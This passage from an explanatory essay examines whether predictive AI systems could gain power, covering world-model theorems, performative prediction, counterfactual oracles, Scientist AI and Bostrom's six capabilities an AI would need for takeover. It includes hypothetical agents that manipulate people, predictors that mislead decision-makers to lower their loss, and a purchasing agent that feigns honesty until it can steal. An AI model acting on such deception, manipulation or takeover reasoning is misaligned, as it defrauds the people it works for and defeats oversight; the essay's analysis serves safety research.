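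An agent's world model has to supply forecasts of this kind. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) defines its task as estimating the probability of the next observation, given the current state and an action. Language models don't automatically do this well. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that one model correctly predicted the next state of a simulated household 16.8% of the time before special training and 76.2% after, though the test used the same measure that the training had rewarded. In *From Word to World* (2025), three examples in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in a simulated science lab from about 57% to 73%. On a simulated shopping site, models prompted with examples remained in the mid-50s.

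### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering is bringing about a chosen outcome, and it includes planning, design and getting around obstacles. It requires both skill and a destination, which is the final goal. They observe that a person can learn to drive without deciding where to go. Means-ends intelligence consists of prediction and skill in steering, but not the final goal.

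They argue that good predictors with the same information will tend to produce similar forecasts, because there is only one reality to check them against. Any system that is good at predicting the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black. But systems that are equally good at steering can aim for different outcomes, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. More data and computing power therefore tend to correct a machine's forecasts without bringing its goals any closer to what people want. This argument restates something close to the orthogonality thesis as an engineering problem.

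The convergence is strongest for forecasts that are checked against outcomes. The reservoir's operators can try only one gate setting before the storm, so two rows of the table are never scored. Two predictors could agree about everything that has happened and still disagree about a plan that nobody has tried. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic AIXI, which never tested its false belief, was an extreme case. Plans for taking over the world are also untested, so skilled forecasters have less reason to agree about them than about the weather.

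Yudkowsky and Soares don't think real machines will keep prediction and steering in separate parts. To forecast well in physics, a system may have to design an experiment and notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next takes some planning. They are right that hard forecasts require this kind of work. But planning one's own calculations is a much smaller step than running a laboratory. A chess program, for example, can search through billions of positions without affecting anything beyond the board.

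### Why a versatile agent must be able to predict

Prediction doesn't supply goals, but an agent that can achieve many different goals can't do without prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
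- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- At least two actions are available, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent accepts goals with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her, as well as goals that offer a choice between such sequences. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

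If these hold, then someone who knows only which action the agent takes for each goal can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$ in the environment. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error has a limit:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose the agent does at least half as well as possible ($\delta = 0.5$) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. For a transition that happens half the time, the estimate must be within 10 percentage points of the true probability. With 10,001 sub-goals, it must be within one percentage point.

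In the proof, a researcher offers the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button turns a lamp green with an unknown probability. The agent must press the button ten times and can choose one of two goals, getting green at most $k$ times or getting green more than $k$ times. Its first action has to show which goal it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of more than two greens is 62%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than" when $k$ is 2. The chance of at most three greens is 65%, so the agent switches to "at most" when the researcher raises $k$ to 3. The researcher infers that three greens in ten is typical and estimates the probability at 0.3, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a forecast. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate, but more presses reduce the error.

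Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. They need to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. The researchers also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

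The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective. An agent that has learned to achieve a wide range of harmless goals has therefore also learned much of what it would need to achieve harmful ones in the same environment.

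Some of the assumptions fit a struggle for power badly. The agent must be able to get back to any state, but a war or a failed coup can't be undone. The bound is also loose for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, the estimate contained in the first example's agent could be anywhere between zero and about 0.7%. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents must also contain a model. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent must know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an agent needs this kind of causal knowledge to adapt when its environment changes.

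### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Modern language models start as base models, which developers train to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Given an instruction, a base model may simply continue the text, for example with more instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes two further steps that turn it into an assistant. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on examples of instructions with good answers. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

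Reinforcement learning changes what the model's probabilities mean. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), developers limit how far the trained model can move from the base model, so training mostly redistributes probability among things the base model might already have written. In the ideal case the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

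where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model reads that a program has failed its tests. It gives a 60% probability to a next line in which the programmer asks a colleague, 30% to one in which she gives up, and 10% to one in which she reads the error log. Only reading the log earns a reward of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, its probability rises to 45%, and with $\beta$ at 0.25 it rises to 86%. The base model's 10% was a forecast of what a programmer would do. The 86% is a tendency to do what training rewarded, and nobody would call it a worse forecast if most programmers still asked a colleague.

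Reinforcement learning can improve a predictive model's abilities as well as direct it toward an end. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a small model trained on school mathematics examples, few of which showed the full reasoning. Its accuracy levelled off during next-token training, but reinforcement learning then quickly raised it to that of a model trained only on examples with full reasoning.

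The assistant still only produces text. Developers make it an agent by giving it memory and tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and running it in a control loop:

1. A program gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes its next step, which may include a command.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

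The task in the record serves as the goal, and the loop turns text into action. Reinforcement learning makes this setup more reliable, but it may not be necessary. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern notes how well GPT-3 could imitate agents through prediction alone. If a program ran whatever commands such a model predicted a determined hacker would type next, the two together would behave somewhat like one. Their ranking of outcomes would come from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict, rather than from a utility function someone had written, and it could change with the prompt.

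### Does learning to act make a model worse at predicting?

In 2024 it looked as though training a model to act might make it worse at predicting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that had undergone RLHF. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting text, including chat data similar to their own training data, and remained worse even after further training on the texts being predicted. They also reused the same phrases in the same order across many answers to one prompt, as if following an outline. Li, Shi and colleagues suggested that the trade-off might be fundamental, because an agent has to make its own future predictable to carry out a long plan, whereas a predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty of the world.

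Those models are now old, but later tests have found similar losses in predicting people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models did better on one-shot games, simple lotteries and the first round of the longer games. Post-training seems to push forecasts towards how people ought to play, which helps until players start to bluff or retaliate.

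Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a smaller but widespread effect in data from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. In the Qwen family, the gap between base models and their instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, offer the explanation that the answer people prefer from an AI need not be the one they would give themselves.

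The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the damage to calibration. In a well-calibrated model, claims made with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one model. The base and supervised versions, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on preferences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

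But when training also rewards accurate prediction, the trade-off can disappear. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model trained on records of psychology experiments, also predicted behaviour better in new experiments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict how environments respond raised its prediction accuracy during computer tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, and that the model also became better at acting. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) found that success rates rose by up to about a further six percentage points when models learned to predict what mattered for the next choice instead of everything they would see.

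Together these results are evidence against the idea that agents must predict badly. But they suggest that current assistants are worse than they could be at predicting how people respond over many rounds. That weakness would seriously handicap a machine that had to outmanoeuvre people. Li and colleagues mention the obvious remedy of combining a model that acts with one that predicts.

### Tools or agents?

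If prediction and action are separable, people could build machines that only advise. Karnofsky argued for this in 2012, in an essay that readers reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Such a "tool" calculates the best action and explains the result to a person, whereas an agent would carry the action out. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, and he thought nearly all software could already run this way. In the terms used here, his tool is more than a predictor because it also searches for plans and ranks them by a standard its user supplies, and it differs from an agent only in that it does not carry out the best plan.

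Yudkowsky replied that much software already acts without human approval, from car stability control to high-frequency trading programs. He also doubted that people could check the advice, because a full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue had to move a pawn would be a tree of billions of positions.

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. If human approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. If approval takes 90% of the time, the maximum gain is about 11%. The second is that agents should become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. Gwern adds that an agent can always do as well as a tool by declining to act. That follows if the agent has learned when to hold back, but it is only a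 claim about performance. A hospital might reasonably accept slower decisions for a lower risk of disaster. Gwern grants that law and fear of rare catastrophes could slow the adoption of agents.

Even a faithful tool may not remain a tool. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if people ask a very capable tool for the best plan, the best plan may be one that the tool itself carries out.

By 2026, the economic argument for building agents had largely prevailed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains that AI companies are trying to build them because users want them and it makes business sense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests that July show how far companies had moved from software that only displays a route. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had proposed another alternative to a single goal-directed mind, a broad collection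 of AI services, but some of those services could still be agents.

It is less clear whether Gwern's claim about intelligence has held up. Reinforcement learning has improved reasoning, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) holds that the base model determines the vast majority of what the final system can do. On that view, most of the learning still comes from predicting a fixed body of text, much as Karnofsky's picture of a tool with a fixed set of data would suggest. The agent's training then makes that knowledge usable.

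*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a predictor deliberately designed without goals and with few ways to act. A later account in *AI Safety* (2026) uses its predictor to supervise agents. When an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the likely consequences before other controls let the patch through. This check could be much faster than human approval, so Gwern's argument about delay applies less strongly to it. The predictor would still need to forecast accurately what would happen if the agent acted, including for actions that no one had ever tried.

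## Could a system that only predicts gain power?

Using a predictor to supervise agents makes sense only if the predictor is safe. Strictly defined, a predictor only issues forecasts, so it could have power only through whoever acts on them. Writers on AI risk have long discussed a similar system called an oracle, which answers questions but takes no other action. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in 2012.

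### Why a predictor might be harmless

The simple case for safety is that log loss rewards accuracy whether the outcome is good or bad, so a predictor trained with it has no preferred outcome and therefore no reason to seek money, computers or its own survival.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, a program trained with ordinary log loss has no goals, but one trained to give one kind of outcome double weight has a preference. A flood forecaster trained to count floods double would get its best expected score by reporting a 46% chance of a flood when the true chance was 30%. This is a preference only in a weak sense,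 because the forecaster exaggerates the risk of floods but does nothing to cause or prevent them.

Dung cites a stronger claim by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2022 that systems trained purely by supervised learning cannot, in principle, have goals. Supervised learning trains a system on examples that come with the right answer, and next-token prediction is usually counted as a form of it. Dung mentions the claim as a possible limit on his own argument for orthogonality, which relies on reinforcement learning. If Butlin is right, a base model has no goals, however well it predicts. But companies also train their commercial models with reinforcement learning, so his claim doesn't cover the systems most people use.

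Training a system to predict also doesn't guarantee that it will be a predictor in the strict sense. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the same training could in principle produce a collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, or an agent that wants its forecasts to be accurate in the long run. Such an agent would be a means-ends agent whose final goal was accuracy. It could benefit from more computers, and it might also want to make the world more predictable by killing people, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

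A pure predictor would make each forecast as accurate as possible, without choosing early forecasts to make later ones easier. Hubinger and colleagues think that training on prediction is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent because the objective is simple, but they would want to inspect a model's internals to check.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a pure predictor affects the world if people read its forecasts. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads officials to take drastic action. The disease then spreads less than forecast, so the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that in many real cases, a forecast instead helps to make itself true.

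*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, turned the idea into a mathematical framework with two standards for a good model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)] \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

- $\theta$ (theta) stands for the model's internal settings.
- $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that the world produces once people use the model with those settings.
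- $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a piece of data $z$, and $E$ is the average over the data.
- $\arg\min$ picks the settings with the lowest average loss.

The model on the left is performatively stable. It fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would give the same model back, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The model on the right is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest loss when each candidate model is scored on the data its own use would produce. The two can differ whenever forecasts affect the data.

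For a single event, a fixed point is a probability that is correct once everyone has heard it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In this example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because publishing any one of them makes it the actual probability of a run.

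A simpler version has two fixed points. Suppose the bank is shaky and the chance of a run is 50% if the newspaper announces a figure below 80%. If it announces 80% or more, depositors get scared and the chance rises to 95%.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.29 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

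Both 50% and 95% are honest forecasts, because each becomes correct once the newspaper prints it. But 95% has a much lower expected loss, since it leaves less uncertainty about what will happen. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the AI, each on a thousand banks like this one. About 500 banks suffer runs with the version that always announces 50%, and about 950 with the version that always announces 95%. If the developer keeps the version with the lower loss, nearly all of the next thousand banks will suffer runs, even though the developer didn't want runs and neither version had the goal of causing them.

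The forecast with the best expected score can be dishonest. Suppose that another bank's chance of a run rises by one percentage point for every four points that the newspaper adds to its forecast, and that 70% is the only forecast that matches the chance it produces. The newspaper scores its AI by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 80% is too high, because it raises the true chance to only 72.5%, but its expected squared error is 0.205. The AI scores better by exaggerating because the exaggeration makes the outcome slightly more certain.

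Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate if publishing it affects the outcome. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. On average, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was about as large as if a forecaster had overstated the probability of one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven.

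### When accuracy rewards influence

These incentives arise only if the training reward depends on the system's effect on the world. For that to happen, developers have to publish the forecasts, let people react, and then score the system on the outcome. A language model trained on old text does not get these incentives from its training, because its forecasts had no effect on that text and influencing people did not increase its reward.

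Training on old text doesn't teach a model to ignore its influence either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such text contains no cases in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't. It does contain people thinking about how forecasts move markets. How a model will treat its own influence when asked about the future therefore depends on how it generalises, and we can't tell that from its training score.

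Retraining on recent outcomes doesn't necessarily push a system towards the more certain outcome, because the result can depend on the starting forecast. If the newspaper's AI starts by announcing 30%, half the shaky banks suffer runs, and its developers correct the forecast to 50%, where it stays. If it starts at 85%, they correct it to 95%. Developers favour 95% over 50% only when they compare forecasts by the outcomes that each one causes. They might have reason to do this, because *Outside the Echo Chamber* shows that a stable model's loss can be far higher than the lowest possible loss.

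Influence of this kind could do a lot of damage, but it falls well short of a plan for dominance. A forecast can bring about only what people would do on hearing it, and a forecast of a bank run would not lead depositors to give a machine control of the bank. Selection for accuracy also doesn't push consistently in one direction. If some other forecast had kept the chance of a run down to 2%, its expected loss would have been about 0.10, and selection would have favoured the forecast that kept depositors calm. Dominance would take a long series of forecasts that all pushed the same way, including some that reduced the system's accuracy now to gain it power later. A pure predictor has no reason to accept that loss of accuracy, though an agent pursuing long-run accuracy might.

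### Taking the influence out of the score

One remedy is to score the system only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 and called it a "counterfactual oracle". A random device hides a small share of the forecasts, perhaps one in a hundred, and the developers score only those. People can read the rest, but those don't affect the system's score. In the shaky-bank example, the newspaper doesn't print the hidden forecasts, so they can't frighten depositors, and half the banks they cover suffer runs. The system therefore scores best by reporting 50%, and it can't improve its score by causing a panic.

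One drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody received it. It might correctly predict that a disease will infect 10,000 people if officials hear nothing, but it can't predict how many will fall ill once officials respond to the forecast. Another drawback is that developers give up most of their chances to score the system.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that even if nobody reads the hidden forecast, a second AI might work out what it would have been and publish that, so the first system's choice of forecast could still affect the outcome. They conclude that developers would probably have to ask for forecasts of a world without any powerful AI. But a predictor might assign such a world so low a probability that it would infer a strange explanation, such as a deceptive AI that had already taken over and was hiding.

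Another remedy is a better scoring rule. For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the forecast's influence is limited. These rules are impractical because they must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. For a human forecaster, this could mean stakes of millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near some other value. The forecaster would also still prefer some honest answers to others. In the three-way bank example, the best answer would be close to 10% or 90%, never 60%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee accuracy to any chosen margin.

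A predictor can also lower its expected loss by misleading people who use its forecasts to make decisions. Suppose that a town can repair an old dam, which would leave a 50% chance of a flood, or do nothing, which would make a flood 99% likely. If the predictor's forecasts are accurate, the town repairs the dam and the predictor's expected loss is 0.69. If it falsely predicts that the repair would be useless, the town does nothing, a flood is almost certain, and the expected loss is 0.06. The false forecast about the repair adds nothing to the loss because the town never makes the repair that would test it.

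*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reviews several answers to this problem. The town could occasionally choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but it would then sometimes have to leave the dam unrepaired on purpose. It could instead reward the predictor for good outcomes, but that would give the predictor a stake in what happens, which the strict reading rules out. The paper's own solution is to use several predictors and reward each for doing better than its rivals. Steering the town towards a predictable disaster would improve all their scores equally, so none would gain by it. This should work as long as the predictors really compete, but copies of one model might all share a false belief about the repair.

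### Predicting what a dangerous agent would write

A text predictor raises another worry, because some of the text it predicts might come from agents with goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine using a very capable language model to do research: a user types the title of a brilliant paper, and the model predicts the rest. To do this well, the model has to infer who probably wrote the paper.

Their analogy is a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would have been human, but in 2022 they were almost certainly machines. Similarly, the better the research a user asks the model for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. If the model predicts that this AI would be hostile, its best prediction is whatever a hostile AI would write to manipulate the reader, even if the model has no hostile intentions of its own.

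The danger grows with the request. As an invented example, suppose the model assigns a 0.1% probability that a hostile superintelligence exists and would plant any document someone might ask for.

| Requested document | Chance that people would write it | Chance that the hostile AI would write it | Probability that the AI is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good survey article | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
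| A major breakthrough | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| A complete solution to AI safety within a year | 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |

Users could try to make a human author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for research from a world where a nuclear war has set civilisation back too far for anyone to build another powerful AI, but enough safety researchers have survived to continue their work. But a user can supply only evidence, such as news reports of the war, which a superintelligence could have faked. No prompt can make the chance of a hostile AI author lower than the chance that such an AI already exists. Their simplest advice is to ask only for work that people could plausibly do. This keeps requests near the top of the table but gives up much of the benefit of a very capable predictor.

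They argue that the method is safe in a world where hostile AI was unlikely and dangerous in a world where it was likely, so it doesn't reduce the overall risk unless someone finds a way around this problem.

The early evidence for the worry was thin. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 once ended an article on the future of AI by saying that "an AI writer" had written it, but Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that its later training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. They also suspected that such models mostly imitated what people write today, even when a prompt claimed to come from the future. A model also can't write a plan beyond its own abilities, although a person of ordinary intelligence trying to act like a hostile superintelligence would still be a bad person to take advice from.

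This route could make a predictor's output part of a plan for power, which a misleading bank forecast is not. But the text still has to persuade someone or reach a program that carries out instructions. If it reaches such a program, people have connected the predictor to something that acts, and the combined system is no longer strictly a predictor.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to avoid both problems. One half of the system proposes causal theories of how the world works. The other half, a neural network, uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It is meant to average over all plausible theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data.

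Suppose two equally good theories disagree about a new drug. One predicts no harm, and the other predicts a 20% chance of serious harm. Scientist AI should report 10%. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on the first theory and report zero. A hospital that rejects any treatment with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would reject the drug if told 10% and use it if told zero.

The design also treats human writing as evidence to explain. If a web page says a bank is financially sound, Scientist AI takes this as evidence that someone wrote the claim, and infers what might have led them to write it. The bank may be sound, or the writer may own shares in it. A user can therefore ask how likely a claim is to be true, rather than what an author would say next. This reduces the risk that a user who wants facts will get a hostile author's words instead.

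Several features are meant to keep goals out:

- The system learns from a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its training score by changing the world.
- Each properly posed question has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so the system has no free choice between self-confirming answers.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.
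- Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would need a longer description. They halve a theory's initial weight for every extra bit, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely initially. But the size of this penalty depends on how much has to be added. A good theory of the world must already describe people and AI agents who have goals, so a hidden agenda might need only a short reference to one of them. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

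A bigger difficulty is that a real network would only approximate the ideal system. The proof that there is one correct answer applies to perfect training, and a trained network could miss a good theory, as scientists do. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in particular fields. Questions about impossible situations are also a problem, because they have no correct probability and the system could give any answer. The remedy is to reject such questions, but if a system has strong evidence that people always read its answers, asking it to suppose that nobody will read one is close to asking about an impossible situation.

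In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But networks that play good chess are also a tiny share of all networks, and training produces them easily because it rewards good play. The argument from rarity therefore works only if training doesn't reward having goals.

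LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, has tried to prove that a predictor can be trained safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that he led, requires that training never reward the system for the effects of its answers, a property called consequence invariance. According to LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper's main result is that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training would push the system towards it. Ordinary code that people can inspect would run any searches or tools, and a guardrail would withhold answers that it rated too risky.

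The argument directly addresses the bank run, because a system that is never rewarded for the consequences of its forecasts has no reason to prefer a forecast of 95% to one of 50%. It also makes more precise the point that a single misleading forecast is far from being a plan. But the argument is mathematical and applies to systems that meet its conditions. Engineers would still have to build such a system and check that it met those conditions.

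They would also have to build it soon enough and large enough to matter. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, in an industry worth roughly a trillion dollars. Bengio said that a predictor that guards an agent must be at least as smart as the agent, and that he hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a full-scale one. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his method for making a system honest changes only the training objective and how developers process the data. If so, a large company could adopt it without restarting its research, though it would still have to pay to train the system.

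### Who would hold the advantage?

Even a perfectly honest predictor could make its owner powerful. Suppose it can identify events that have a 60% chance of happening when everyone else thinks the chance is 50%. Each day, the owner bets a fifth of his current money on one of these events at even odds. After a year of typical luck, with 219 wins and 146 losses, he has about 1,500 times his starting money. In practice, he would run out of people willing to bet against him long before then. Any winnings would belong to the owner, and the predictor's score would be the same if he had never placed a bet.

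The advantage depends on keeping the forecasts private. If a general learns where the enemy will attack, she can move her troops there. But if the enemy reads the same forecast, they will attack somewhere else, and the forecast will be wrong. Secrecy therefore makes forecasts both more accurate and more valuable, so owners have a strong motive to keep the best predictors to themselves.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse Scientist AI to design biological weapons or to work out how to suppress opposition and destabilise governments. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Their technical safeguard is a second copy of the system, which estimates the harm an answer could do and blocks the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. An owner who controlled both copies could raise the threshold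 or switch off the second copy. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough to prevent misuse, so they also call for laws and international treaties.

In this case the goals come from people, who already have the capacity for goal reflection that Müller and Cannon expect in a general intelligence. But some people think carefully about their aims and still want to rule others, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity. A group with either aim could act on it without help from the system and would need a predictor only for its forecasts.

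## Which capabilities would dominance require, and can means-ends intelligence supply them?

Good forecasts would help anyone who wanted to rule the world, but a ruler also needs money, allies, weapons and a way to beat the opposition. Bostrom's 2014 book names six skills that might be particularly important to an AI with that aim. *Superintelligence 8*, a session of the online reading group on the book, lists them with their uses:

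- Improving its own intelligence.
- Strategy, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation, to escape human control and win support.
- Hacking, to steal money and computing power, or to escape.
- Technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic production, to earn money to spend on the takeover.

The power premise of the repaired argument is that enough means-ends skill in enough domains could make a system dominant. This premise is false if any skill essential to a takeover also requires goal reflection.

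### What the six skills need

Each of the six involves predicting, searching for options, understanding other people and getting hold of resources, in different proportions.

| Skill | What to predict | What to search for | Whose minds to model | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | Whether a change to a program will make it more capable | Better designs and training methods | Hardly anyone's, unless researchers have to help | Computers for experiments |
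| Strategy | How a situation will develop over months or years | Plans that still work when opponents respond | Rivals and allies | Money, staff or anything else to deploy |
| Social manipulation | How someone will react to a message | Words, offers and threats | The target's beliefs, loyalties and values | A way to reach people |
| Hacking | How a computer system will respond to unusual input | Flaws, and ways to combine them | Careless users and watchful defenders | Network access |
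| Technology research | What an untested device or substance will do | Designs and informative experiments | Few, apart from suppliers and regulators | Laboratories, materials and time |
| Economic production | Costs, demand and prices | Products, and cheaper ways to make them | Customers, workers and competitors | Capital and permission to trade |

No capability in the table requires the agent to ask whether its final goal is worth pursuing. Improving its own intelligence comes closest, because an agent that designs a more capable successor has to decide what goal to give it, and for that it needs some description of its own goal. But it can check that the successor has the same goal without judging the goal, much as a clerk can check a copy of a contract without having an opinion on the terms.

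An agent can get better at prediction, search and understanding people by learning and thinking, but it can't get resources by thought alone. If it needs a laboratory, for example, it has to buy, borrow or steal one, or persuade someone who has one to help.

An AI might not need all six skills at the start. If it were very good at AI research, it could build social skills for itself. One participant in *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI that was brilliant at manipulation could instead get human researchers to improve it.

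### Modelling a value and holding it

Social manipulation is the skill that most obviously involves ethics. People refuse bribes, keep costly promises and report their own colleagues, so an agent that ignored moral motives would often be wrong about what they will do. It needs an accurate model of those motives, which is different from having them. The expected-utility rule makes the difference clear:

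$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, V)\, U(o)$$

Here $V$ stands for the agent's beliefs about what other people value, and the other symbols are unchanged. These beliefs affect the probabilities because they help the agent forecast how people will respond to an action. Any values of the agent's own would be part of $U$.

For example, an agent needs another firm's consent to a deal worth 100 units and must offer the firm's director a share. She dislikes unfair splits and is likely to reject them.

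| Offer | Chance that she accepts | What the agent keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 18 |
| 30 | 60% | 42 |
| 50 | 95% | 47.5 |

When the director knows the deal is worth 100, the agent offers her half, just as a fair-minded agent would. But if she wrongly believes the deal is worth only 40, an offer of 20 looks fair to her. The agent then has a 95% chance of keeping 80, or 76 on average, whereas a fair-minded agent would still offer her 50. The two agents behave differently only when the director doesn't know what the deal is worth, and the unfair one then profits from understanding what she considers fair.

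A critic could answer that people understand values partly by being moved by them. Someone who has never felt guilty, for example, may be bad at predicting who will confess. Railton's hypothesis that moral and non-moral learning depend on each other might extend this point to machines. But a machine can also learn from an enormous record of what people have said and done. Developers can score its forecasts against that record, and the score doesn't depend on whether the machine shares anyone's motives.

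### Earning trust

People rarely give money or authority to someone they don't trust, so a takeover that relied on human help would need trust as well. For example, an agent that does a company's purchasing might gain 10 units of resources from each month of honest work, and the company plans to keep it for two years. It could steal 100 units now, but the company would then shut it down. Two years of honest work would bring it 240 units, so the agent stays honest.

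After a year, the company is so pleased with the agent that it puts it in charge of all its accounts. The agent could now steal 1,000 units, while the remaining year of honest work is worth only 120, so it steals. It earned the company's trust without valuing honesty, and its good record poorly predicted what it would do with more power. In a similar stage of Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares in secret.

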